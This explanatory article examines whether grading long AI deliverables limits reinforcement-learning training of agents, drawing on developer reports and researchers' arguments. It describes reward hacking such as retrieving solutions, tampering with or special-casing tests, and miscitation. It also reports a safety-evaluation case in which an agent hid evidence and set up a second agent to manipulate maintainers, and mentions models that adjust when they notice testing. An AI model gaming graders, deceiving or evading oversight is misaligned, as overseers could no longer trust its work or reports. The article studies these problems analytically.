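# Grading long, open-ended AI work as a limit on training agents

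## How agents are trained on graded work

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. Developers improve agents largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a *grader* scores the result, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a test suite, another model, a person or a mixture, and its score is the *reward*. A *checkable reward* is one that a fixed rule computes, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known one. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

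Since 2024, training agents on graded work has brought large gains on problems whose answers a program can check in seconds. But much valuable work, such as a large codebase, a research programme or a long report, would take a skilled person weeks or more, and no simple rule can determine whether the result is good. Some researchers expect the difficulty of grading such *long deliverables* to hold back training on them, while others expect developers to find ways round it. Much of the disagreement is about what a grader contributes to training and what happens when the grader is wrong.

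### The training loop

Each training task comes as an *environment*, which consists of instructions, a workspace with tools, and a grader. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team describes how it makes environments from the public history of software projects. The team takes a change that fixed a reported problem, separates the fix from the accompanying tests, and restores the project to its earlier, broken state. The agent gets the problem description and the broken project. The grader is a script that runs the tests, and the team accepts it only if it fails the broken project and passes the repaired one.

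Training then goes round a loop:

1. The model makes several separate attempts at the same task. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. The grader gives each finished attempt a reward.
3. The training program compares each reward with those of the other attempts.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that the choices made in better-than-average attempts become more probable, and those made in worse-than-average attempts less so.

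An *attempt* here means one complete run at the task, which papers call a "rollout" or "trajectory". An attempt at a maths question is a single response, while an agent's attempt may contain hundreds of actions, each of which can change the workspace. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formally defines ordinary training of a language model as a one-step decision problem that ends when the model responds, whereas an agent acts over many steps in a world it sees only in part. Their scheme allows a reward on completion and smaller ones for progress along the way.

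Many systems use only the reward at the end of an attempt. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a model that operates a computer through its screen. When an attempt ends, a program inspects the state of the machine and returns a number between 0 and 1, and every token (word or piece of a word) the model produced during the attempt gets the same credit. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the code editor company Cursor, describes an agent that handles very long tasks by summarizing its own progress, and the final reward applies to those summaries too. A sensible action in a failed attempt therefore becomes less likely, along with everything else in that attempt, and good actions are separated from bad ones only by averaging over many attempts.

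### The group-relative advantage

The comparison in the third step has a widely used formula. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), to avoid training a second large model just to predict rewards. For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the *advantage* of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the attempt's choices more likely and a negative one makes them less likely.

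Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a bug fix and two pass the tests. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{(2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2)/8} \approx 0.433$. Each passing attempt gets $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failing one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. (The exact values depend on the convention for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Dividing by seven instead of eight gives +1.62 and −0.54.) Other results from eight attempts work out as follows:

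| Attempts that pass | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When all eight attempts at a task get the same score, every reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With zero numerators, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, however much computing power the attempts used, so training works only if the grader can tell attempts at the same task apart.

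Developers pick their tasks with this in mind. *GLM-5* (2026), from a Chinese team, describes keeping mathematics and science problems that the team's previous model solved rarely or never but that stronger models could solve. Partial credit also helps, because eight attempts that all fall short can still differ in score. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes rewards proportional to the fraction of tests passed as established practice in training on code.

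The table also shows how heavily the formula weights a rare success. A lone pass among eight attempts gets +2.65, which is useful if the pass is real. If all eight attempts were wrong but the grader passed one, that attempt also gets +2.65. Cursor dropped the division by the standard deviation because it magnifies trivial differences when every attempt in a group is equally correct. If seven attempts score 1.00 and the eighth scores 0.99 because it was slightly wordy, the wordy one gets −2.65, the same as a lone failure. *GLM-5* keeps the division for reasoning problems, with groups of 32, and subtracts only the mean for agent tasks.

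### Fine-tuning on selected attempts

Developers can use a grader to improve a model without reinforcement learning. They collect many attempts, keep the ones the grader passed, and train the model to imitate them, a procedure known as rejection sampling followed by supervised fine-tuning. The GLM team use it for coding and agent tasks. When a selected attempt contains a mistake that the agent later corrected, they leave the mistake in the text but don't train the model to reproduce it.

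Failed attempts contribute nothing when a model is trained only on filtered successes, but in reinforcement learning they make the model less likely to repeat what it did. The bigger difference is that reinforcement learning keeps drawing new attempts from the updated model. If the model earns a reward through a flaw in the grader, its next attempts will use the flaw more often, and the grader will reward those too. Filtering can also let bad work into the training data, but the model's use of the flaw won't keep increasing unless the developer collects and filters new attempts.

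### What checkable rewards achieved in maths and code

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first prominent demonstration that large-scale reinforcement learning could improve the long chain of reasoning a model writes before it answers. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reports that o1 solved 74% of problems on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, with one try each, against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. On Codeforces, a competitive programming site, o1 scored at the 89th percentile of human competitors, up from GPT-4o's 11th. The announcement does not describe the rewards OpenAI used. Human raters preferred a preview version of o1 to GPT-4o by a large margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some natural-language tasks.

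Two months later, *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open training recipe, introduced the name RLVR and its simplest form, in which the model receives a fixed reward if a program verifies its answer and zero otherwise. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a detailed recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The first model it describes, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went straight from predicting text to reinforcement learning, without imitating worked solutions. It produced 16 answers to each question. A rule checked final answers in mathematics, test cases checked programs, and answers in the required format earned a second reward of equal weight. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 updates. Each update used 512 answers, so the graders scored about 5.3 million answers, which would have taken a person about 44 working years at one minute each.

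DeepSeek deliberately avoided learned reward models in this training. A learned reward model is a neural network that predicts how good a response is, usually after training on examples of human preferences. DeepSeek had observed that during large-scale training the agent finds ways to score well with such a model without doing better work. Retraining the reward model also takes computing power and complicates the rest of the training process. For general helpfulness, which rules could not grade, the company trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because longer use risked teaching the agent to exploit them.

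*DeepSeek-R1* also lists areas where DeepSeek had barely applied the recipe. Software engineering tasks took so long to evaluate that the company had done little reinforcement learning on them, and the model was not much better at them than its predecessor. For writing, it was hard to build a reliable grader.

Developers soon began training agents on software engineering. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes training on web search and code generation, which the team chose because a program could check the outcome. Six months later, the team had more than 10,000 environments with checkable outcomes for its next model, many from real software projects.

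### Graders now in use

The companies with the strongest closed models publish little about their graders, so the best guide is what other developers have written about their 2026 training recipes, which combine several kinds of grader. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek still uses rules and test cases where work is easy to verify. For other work, it has replaced its older reward model, which output only a number, with a language model that judges attempts using a rubric (a list of criteria). The same network serves as agent and judge, and training improves it in both roles.

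Cursor rewards correctness, brevity and sound engineering practice, and adds smaller rewards for coding style and communication. It introduced some of these in response to behavior it saw during training, such as the model leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments. The Qwen Team grades bug fixes with tests, web design with a model that clicks through the finished page in a live browser, and everyday agent work with feedback from real users. For long tasks, it uses a *judging agent*, which inspects the generated codebase and probes it over several rounds.

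Developers disagree about how far to trust *model judges*, which are language models that score work by reading it. The GLM team combines these judges with rules and reward models, and finds them noisier than reward models but harder to exploit. The Qwen Team considers vulnerability to exploitation the judges' main weakness once the agent grows stronger.

### How graders go wrong

A *false positive* is bad work that the grader passes, and a *false negative* is good work that it fails. In training, the agent becomes more likely to repeat a mistake after a false positive and less likely to repeat something it did well after a false negative. *The Verification Horizon* gives examples of how tests produce these errors. Some task descriptions are only a few words long or refer to a private discussion the agent cannot see. Some tests check behaviour unrelated to the description, and a few require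 the agent to reproduce a typo from the original code. Developers look for false positives with *held-out tests*, which the agent never sees.

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without doing what the task's author wanted. The Qwen Team treat it as a kind of false positive in which the agent actively exploits a weakness, for instance by finding the original fix online. Their automated review found that one model retrieved solution material in 4.3% of its attempts. Those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. Attempts that tampered with the tests, however, passed less often than average. When a shortcut does raise the pass rate among attempts at the same task, the advantage formula will reinforce it.

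### Time horizon

The common measure of how long a task agents can manage is the *time horizon*, which the evaluation organisation METR introduced in March 2025. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and times them, runs the agent on each task six times, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs, and the human in the comparison is closer to a new contractor than to someone who knows the project.

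METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. When METR scored work as a whole instead, agents did substantially worse. One of the main researchers pointed out in a January 2026 note for METR that anything a program can grade can also become a training environment, so it is hard to write gradable tasks that do not overstate how agents perform on real work. A long deliverable takes weeks, but as of May 2026 METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had.

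### Three long deliverables

If an agent writes a large codebase from scratch, such as a hospital billing system, the grader can run it and check the behaviour described in the specification. But real requests tend to specify little. In Cursor's own benchmark, drawn from its engineers' working sessions, the median request is 390 characters long and the median change is 181 lines, while public benchmarks use descriptions of 1,185 to 3,055 characters for changes of 7 to 10 lines. A request for a whole system leaves far more unspecified. The grader would therefore also have to test cases that nobody wrote down, read the source for security holes and needless complexity, and judge whether another engineer could change the system in a year's time, most reliably by having one try.

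A research programme might consist of six months of experiments on why a battery material degrades. A grader couldn't judge it from the final paper alone, because a paper can leave out the runs that went badly. The grader would also need the raw data, the analysis code and records of abandoned work, and would probably have to repeat some of the experiments in a laboratory. Whether the question deserved six months may depend on what other researchers later do with the answer. The training loop also requires several attempts at the same programme, each graded separately.

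When an agent writes a long report, for instance on how a country could replace its coal plants, everything the grader must judge is at least in the report or its sources. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) treats all the searching, cross-checking and writing as one attempt, and a model judge uses a rubric to set the reward at the end. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a model scores the report from 0 to 4 on one criterion at a time. Some criteria require a specific, correct fact, and others require reasoning, such as a comparison. These scores cover only what somebody thought to list, whereas a thorough grader would also open the cited sources to see whether they support the sentences that cite them, search for evidence the report left out, and check that the costs on page 90 follow from the assumptions on page 12.

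## The case that grading will limit training on long tasks

The argument for a limit starts from the success of training with rewards that can be checked automatically. If agents improved fastest on tasks where a program could score millions of attempts, they should improve more slowly where scoring is slow, expensive or unreliable. Scoring long deliverables is often all three. Some people who make this argument expect training on long tasks to falter, while others expect it to continue but reward the wrong things.

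### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gave the argument its best-known form. Some tasks, such as a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easy the task is to check, which depends on five conditions:

1. **Objective truth:** everyone agrees what a good solution is.
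2. **Speed:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. **Scale:** many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. **Low noise:** the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. **Graded quality:** it is easy to rank several solutions to the same problem.

A task that meets all five allows many updates to the model, each carrying a lot of information. Wei's prime example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One problem it worked on was finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one, and a program can measure any proposed answer immediately.

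Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, arrived at a similar list. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, he requires that an agent can restart the task and make many attempts, and that some automated process can reward each one. His slogan, which O'Reilly reprints, is that this kind of software "easily automates what you can verify". He and Wei both use the idea to explain why AI is far better at some tasks than at others that people find no harder.

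Wei's law is an optimistic prediction that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to check. The case for a limit depends instead on AI doing badly where checking is hard, and he has less evidence for that. He observes that nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years met the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most benchmarks so far. But he adds that a benchmark that didn't meet those conditions would have struggled to become popular. The popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks that could show whether AI does badly on them.

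### The five conditions applied to long work

Wei considers large software easy to check. He says a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. However, a layperson would notice a photo that failed to load but not a security flaw that let strangers read private messages. Wei considers essays hard to check because verifying every statement in one can take longer than writing it. The hospital billing system and the report on replacing coal plants, described earlier, show how far each condition holds.

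**Objective truth.** Hospital staff can agree on whether an invoice adds up, but engineers would find it harder to agree on whether the program that produced it is well designed. *The Verification Horizon* points out that even for a single bug, valid fixes range from repairing the cause to suppressing the symptom, and both pass the same tests. The coal report contains plain facts, such as each plant's capacity, but its recommendation depends on forecasts and on how much a reader cares about jobs in mining towns.

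**Grading long tasks is slow.** Testing a whole billing system may take minutes or hours, and reading its code carefully takes days. DeepSeek's graders scored 5.3 million answers in its first reasoning run, which would take a person about 21,000 years at one working day per answer. Developers could use fewer attempts for longer tasks, but each attempt would then have to teach the model more. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives a reason to doubt that it would. A pass or a fail carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. Ord estimates that training on the longest chains of reasoning yielded less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 model about 16 million tokens for each task in one of its test suites, and a pass or a fail on an attempt of that length would still carry at most one bit. If only 5% of attempts pass, the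 average falls to about 0.29 bits. Even a perfect pass-or-fail grader could not provide more information than this, but a grader that gave partial credit could.

Computers can run thousands of test suites side by side, and thousands of copies of a model judge can read reports. Grading is harder to scale when the verdict depends on something outside the computer. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's 2026 interview *Ryan Greenblatt*, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, gives the examples of running a successful business and negotiating a trade deal, which are "very hard to containerize". A grader would need a separate hospital for each attempt to find out whether clerks can work with the billing system, and a country to find out whether the coal plan works.

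**Low noise.** Tests measure only the behaviour someone thought to test. According to the Qwen Team, covering every feature and unusual case of a whole codebase can easily take hundreds of tests, and each new design brings unusual cases that tests written in advance will miss. Someone grading a report may rely on signs that usually accompany good work, such as fluent prose and a long bibliography, but an agent can produce both without having done the research.

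**Graded quality.** The fraction of tests passed can be used to rank codebases, but a billing system that passes 95% of its tests is useless if the other 5% cover payments. Two reports may be hard to rank if one has better data and the other better reasoning. Wei concedes that most benchmarks don't meet this condition, and suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems. That takes little compute for maths questions, but a lot when an agent needs hours or days for each problem.

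Wei treats these conditions as changeable. Someone can write an answer key or a thorough set of tests in advance, which makes every later attempt easier to check. Competition mathematics became easy to grade this way. But a custom billing system would need its own tests, which the developer could use only for that task and perhaps a few like it.

### Cheap, faithful and robust

Wei's conditions describe a grader that faces a fixed set of solutions. In training, the solutions change in response to the grader, so a verdict that followed quality closely on the first day may not do so on the thirtieth. The Qwen Team builds this into its own list of requirements. A grader should be *scalable*, meaning cheap enough to run as often as training demands. It should be *faithful*, reflecting what the user really wants. And it should be *robust*, so that its verdicts stay faithful when a stronger agent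 is trying to score well. In the team's view, each common type of grader tends to lack one of these:

| Grader | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Yes | No, they cover a thin layer of what the user wants | Relatively |
| Model judge | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger agent learns to exploit it |
| Human expert | No | Yes | Yes |

The team gives two reasons why no grader has all three. First, users often cannot state everything they want until they see a result that violates it, so any grader written beforehand only approximates their wishes. A hospital might ask for a system that sends reminders for unpaid bills, and discover only afterwards that it didn't want them sent to patients who had died. Second, training widens the gap, because as the agent learns to satisfy the grader, it also learns to exploit the places where the grader departs from the user's wishes. *The Verification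 Horizon* calls reward hacking an inevitable result of sustained training towards an imperfect objective.

The Qwen Team concludes only that no *fixed* grader can stay useful as agents improve, so developers must keep rebuilding graders alongside the agents. Its experiments, in which improved graders produced better agents, are consistent with this. On this account, grading takes repeated work, but it would limit how far training can go only if each rebuilding were harder than the last and help from better agents did not make up for the added difficulty.

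### When good attempts are rare

Long tasks have a further problem even if the grader is fairly accurate. Suppose it passes 90% of good work and 10% of bad work. If $p$ is the share of attempts that are good, the share of passed attempts that are good is

$$\frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1-p)}$$

For 1,000 attempts, this works out as follows:

| Attempts that are good | Good attempts passed | Bad attempts passed | Share of passes that are good |
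|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The grader is equally accurate in every row, but a smaller share of its passes are good in the lower rows because there is more bad work for it to pass by mistake. If only 5% of attempts are good, the grader would have to pass about 0.5% of bad work, instead of 10%, for 90% of its passes to be good. Long tasks tend to start near the bottom of the table because agents succeed less often the further a task is beyond their time horizon.

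The group-relative formula makes these mistakes damaging. With 5% good attempts, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no good attempt. With a perfect grader, the model would learn nothing from these groups. But the 90/10 grader passes at least one attempt in 57% of them, and training then reinforces bad work. A developer could make the grader stricter, but it would probably fail more of the good attempts too, and the model would learn nothing from more of the groups.

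The harm this does depends on why the bad work passes. Suppose a developer keeps the attempts that pass, trains the model until its new attempts contain the same mixture of good and bad as the kept ones, and repeats. In one case, each bad attempt has a 10% chance of passing by luck. In the other, a tenth of the bad attempts use a trick that always passes, and the rest always fail. The grader starts with the same error rates in both cases.

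| Rounds of selection | Good attempts if errors are luck | Good attempts if a trick always passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 81% | 30% |
| 3 | 97% | 28% |
| 10 | over 99% | 16% |

A model cannot learn to repeat luck, so good work, which passes nine times as often as bad work, soon becomes the norm. The trick passes every time, while good work passes only nine times in ten, so a model that can learn the trick slowly comes to use it instead of doing good work. After ten rounds, the model that learned the trick passes 98% of the time and the model that learned the task passes 90% of the time, so a developer who looked only at the pass rate would choose the wrong one. The example is simplified, but it shows that a noisy grader can still train an agent well if the agent cannot learn to cause the grader's errors.

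### Optimisation seeks out a grader's errors

Those who expect grading to limit training think that agents will learn to produce flawed work that passes. An agent makes a huge number of varied attempts during training, and each update reinforces whatever passed. The agent can therefore learn a trick that nobody intended, without understanding it at first. Longer work also has more places for such tricks. In a program of 50,000 lines, the agent might special-case the inputs that the tests use, and in a 100-page report it might cite real papers for claims they do not support.

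On a hard task, a trick that usually fails can still earn more reward than honest work. Suppose honest attempts pass 5% of the time and the grader catches a certain trick four times in five. The trick passes 20% of the time, so it earns four times as much as honest work. If a pass earns a reward of 1, the developer can make the trick earn less than honest work by subtracting 0.19 whenever the grader catches it. But penalties also reward an agent for avoiding detection, and Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that monitors that are useful early in training may later fail to detect reward hacking.

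Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on human ratings, spoke alongside the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. They argued that training gives a model an incentive to get a high score, which is different from teaching it to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading as they become more complex (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano described an agent built on Anthropic's Claude that posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub during a safety evaluation. When the human maintainers obstructed it, the agent hid evidence of what it had done and set up a second agent, posing as a user of the product, to persuade them that the request was reasonable. This happened in a test, not in training, but it casts some doubt on how well human reviewers can resist manipulation.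 In another of the lectures, Christiano said that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If so, good results on checked work may be weak evidence of how a system behaves when nobody is checking.

Christiano does not conclude that AI will stay bad at long tasks. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacks will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. (Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, and gave the interview as a private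 citizen.) The premise that agents learn to exploit graders thus supports two forecasts, one in which agents never become much good at work that is hard to grade, and another in which they become very good at it but people cannot trust them to do it as asked.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

The general question behind these arguments, which alignment researchers have debated for years, is whether checking work is easier than doing it. Many people assume that it is, and cite P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science, as support. Roughly, NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and the conjecture implies that some of these are hard to solve. Sceptics reply that this covers only problems already selected for being easy to check. Outside the class, checking can be harder than doing. For example, anyone can write a program that stops, such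 as one that prints a word and ends, but no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Similarly, a computer can easily multiply two large primes, while someone who sees only the product may be unable to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

Those who think checking work is easier than doing it respond with everyday cases. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, investigators catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell that a piece of software is useful without being able to write it. A client also does not have to judge every possible program, and can send back one whose behaviour is impossible to follow and ask for a simpler program or an accompanying proof. This weakens an argument in a footnote to *The Verification Horizon*, which cites Rice's theorem, a generalisation of the halting problem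 result. The theorem rules out a checker that works on all programs, but a grader can fail the programs it cannot follow, and the agent will then learn to write ones the grader can follow.

The sceptics' best reply is that a reviewer who misses some errors can still be useful because most authors are not trying to slip errors past the reviewer. An author who is trying can concentrate on hiding one flaw, while the reviewer has to check everything. Even an honest error can last, as when mathematicians generally accepted Alfred Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years.

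The defenders point out that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody has shown where it is. A person who could never have found a security hole can watch another program use it to break in. Checking could therefore become a search for flaws by AI systems. But confirming each reported flaw does not establish that none remain, and a reward for finished work depends partly on what the search missed. Some defenders say that a meaningful chance of detection is enough for delegating work to AI. That may be true when the agent is no longer being trained. During training, whether it is enough depends on how often honest attempts succeed and how heavily the developer penalises tricks, as shown by the example of the trick that the grader catches four times in five.

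### Who holds the view

Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, states the view with little qualification. In the abstract of *New Frontier of AI*, a talk for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, the company describes progress as "increasingly bottlenecked by verification asymmetry". It contrasts rapid gains in mathematics and code with limited progress in research planning and strategic decisions. It also promotes its method of training on rubrics and its environments for training agents. The diagnosis may still be right, but there is reason to look for other evidence because Scale AI benefits if developers believe that grading is the bottleneck and that they can buy a solution.

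Patel (2025) raises broader doubts in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He describes "an entire supply chain" of companies that build training environments for particular skills, such as navigating a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He argues that this approach of training on checkable outcomes would be doomed if AI were close to learning as people do. His views had shifted somewhat by the time of his interview with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He found Greenblatt's case for very rapid progress plausible, but he still thought that AI progress depended heavily on data from human experts, and he doubted that skill at checkable tasks would carry over to running a company or persuading a president.

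Patel's example from research was the discovery of scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, data and computing power. Researchers can eventually confirm the value of such an idea when it helps them train a better large model, but that result takes much longer and costs much more to get than the result of a small experiment. Greenblatt thinks most AI research is relatively easy to check. When Patel asked him on the Dwarkesh Podcast which part was hardest to check, Greenblatt chose decisions about very large experiments, where researchers get only a few tries.

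## The case that the limit will be overcome

Some people who expect developers to get past the grading problem think that preparation can make long deliverables easier to grade, or that better models will grade them well. Others expect agents to learn most of what they need from shorter tasks, or expect developers to pay for whatever grading remains. People in both groups rarely claim that long deliverables are easy to grade, but they can point out that some forecasters have underestimated AI agents before.

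### Writing the answer key in advance

The first argument builds on Jason Wei's point that writing tests or an answer key in advance makes every later attempt easier to check. Some attempts can still take work to check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the task of naming a Dutch footballer as an example. A list of famous players helps, but the grader still has to look up any name that isn't on it.

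Yegon Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* describes an answer key as *privileged information*, meaning information that the grader has but could not have worked out from the problem and the solution alone. Without the key, checking an answer to a competition maths problem is almost as hard as finding it. The grader needs the key only during training, and the agent can then work on new problems that have no key. A developer can therefore spread the cost of an expensive key over all the work the agent later does.

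Even so, each long task seems to need its own answer key. Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments, proposes using existing software as the key, a method it calls *replication training* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025, *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*). The agent receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. A grader can then give both programs the same inputs and compare their behavior. The company would start with simple command-line tools, such as encryption tools, and move on to websites, professional software and games.

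Barnett and colleagues chose existing software as a source of tasks because there is so much of it. They estimate that reinforcement learning on the scale of a leading model's initial training on text would need tasks worth about 10,000 years of human work. The roughly 600,000 maths problems used to train DeepSeek-R1 amount to only about six years, at five minutes each. People have already put the necessary amount of work into software. Barnett and colleagues estimate that a single large product, such as the game GTA V, took on the order of 10,000 years of work.

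The argument depends on enough valuable work having either an original to copy or tests that can be written beforehand. An existing hospital billing system could be used to grade an agent's version, which would have to produce the same invoices. A published report on replacing coal plants would be harder to grade against, because a report that disagreed with it might be better. Barnett and colleagues concede that good tests take substantial engineering effort and that programmers seldom need exact copies. They also doubt that replication training would make agents competent at high-level management or at planning outside software.

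Preparation may still help with parts of a task. Kim points out that a problem that is hard to check as a whole may contain smaller ones that are easier to check. For the coal report, a developer could prepare a table of every plant's capacity and a program that recalculates the costs. In Patel's 2025 interview *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, used similar reasoning to predict that AI would help win a Nobel Prize before it wrote a Pulitzer-winning novel, because more of the steps in scientific work can be verified. But a report can still give bad advice even if all its capacity figures and calculations are correct.

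### Better models as better graders

A model used as a grader can improve along with the agent, and DeepSeek already trains one network in both roles. Kim argues that training on checkable answers also teaches an agent to tell right solutions from wrong ones, because an agent that recognises a wrong approach and backtracks earns more reward. Consistent with this, *The Verification Horizon* reports that a newer version of the Qwen Team's model ranked generated codebases more accurately than an older one.

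Agents can also use this skill while they work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt writes that on a well-specified software engineering (SWE) task, an agent can write its own tests and then spend a very long time using them to improve the program. If several agents write tests separately, a mistake by one of them is less likely to ruin the project.

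As agents improve, an unchanged grader's passing grades become more reliable, because there is less bad work for it to pass by mistake. Agents also have less incentive to trick the grader. A trick that passes 20% of the time gets more reward than honest work when honest attempts rarely pass, but less once they pass 30% of the time. This assumes that the better agent has not found a better trick.

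Some tasks may look impossible to grade only because current attempts are so bad. For *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026), a researcher asked twelve models, released over three years, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety, and checked their programs against 14 requirements. The earliest programs were so far from working that a grader would have had almost no basis for ranking them. Later ones met some requirements and missed others, so the same list could be used to rank them. However, the researcher knew what a correct program had to do because the experiment was already published. Someone doing original research would have no such list.

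Better models will solve the problem only if their ability to judge work improves at least as fast as their ability to produce bad work that looks good. This is uncertain, partly because a model that both produces and judges work brings the same misconceptions to each task. If it misunderstands how a hospital divides a bill between insurer and patient, it will probably put the mistake into both a billing program and its tests. Greenblatt also finds that AI systems have poor taste and judgment in many fields, meaning that they make bad decisions when the right choice isn't obvious. Grading research requires this kind of judgment, which he thinks is improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to act as agents.

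### Learning from shorter and more checkable tasks

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects skills to carry over from work that is easy to check to work that isn't, and says in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that this is already happening to a substantial degree. He compares it with the history of language models. The first ones learned from narrow collections of text and did poorly on other kinds. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a much broader sample of the web, and it picked up abilities nobody had specifically taught it, such as roughly predicting a house's price from a list of sizes and prices. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change as it spreads from maths contests to code and many other tasks. Anthropic therefore aims for a broad mixture of training environments and doesn't try to cover every skill.

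Carry-over from shorter tasks would help with long ones even if it was incomplete. If an agent succeeds at 1% of its attempts, only 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a success to learn from. If practice on shorter tasks has raised its success rate to 20%, 83% of groups do. The agent would then need far fewer long attempts, and a developer could use slower and more expensive rewards for them. Douglas told Patel that long tasks can be easier to judge in one respect, because they lead to real outcomes, such as whether a website stays up, whether people like it, or whether a business makes money. His colleague Trenton Bricken added that agents could rehearse the difficult parts of a task separately, as people do. Douglas accepted that some rewards will stay slow, since progress in biology depends partly on how fast cells grow.

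Long tasks may also differ less from short ones than they seem to. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) observes that people can rarely divide an hour of debugging between several workers, but they routinely divide a month-long project. She suggests that many large software projects might be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, an agent that can reliably do two weeks' work could, with enough planning and record-keeping, do a project of any size.

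How well this works depends on how often the agent catches its own mistakes. Suppose a month-long project consists of 20 day-long tasks and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time.

| Mistakes the agent notices and repairs | Chance that all 20 tasks end up right |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Half | 60% |
| Nine in ten | 90% |

Checking therefore matters here too, although the agent now does it. Cotra thinks that complete division "probably won't fully work", because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. A commenter on Greenblatt's post suggests that agents may have done well on huge software tasks largely because such tasks are easy to delegate. If so, agents would do less well on work that is hard to split among people who know little about the rest of the project.

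The premise is that broad practice also teaches the skills that short tasks don't exercise, such as choosing a research question or keeping a report's argument consistent over 100 pages. Amodei himself has a little doubt about this. He told Patel that he was 90% confident of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His one fundamental uncertainty was about tasks nobody can easily verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR or writing a novel. If he is wrong about such tasks, he expects AI to do all the checkable work but only part of the rest. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* mostly agrees with him, but adds that a model's skills work less well on kinds of task it wasn't trained on.

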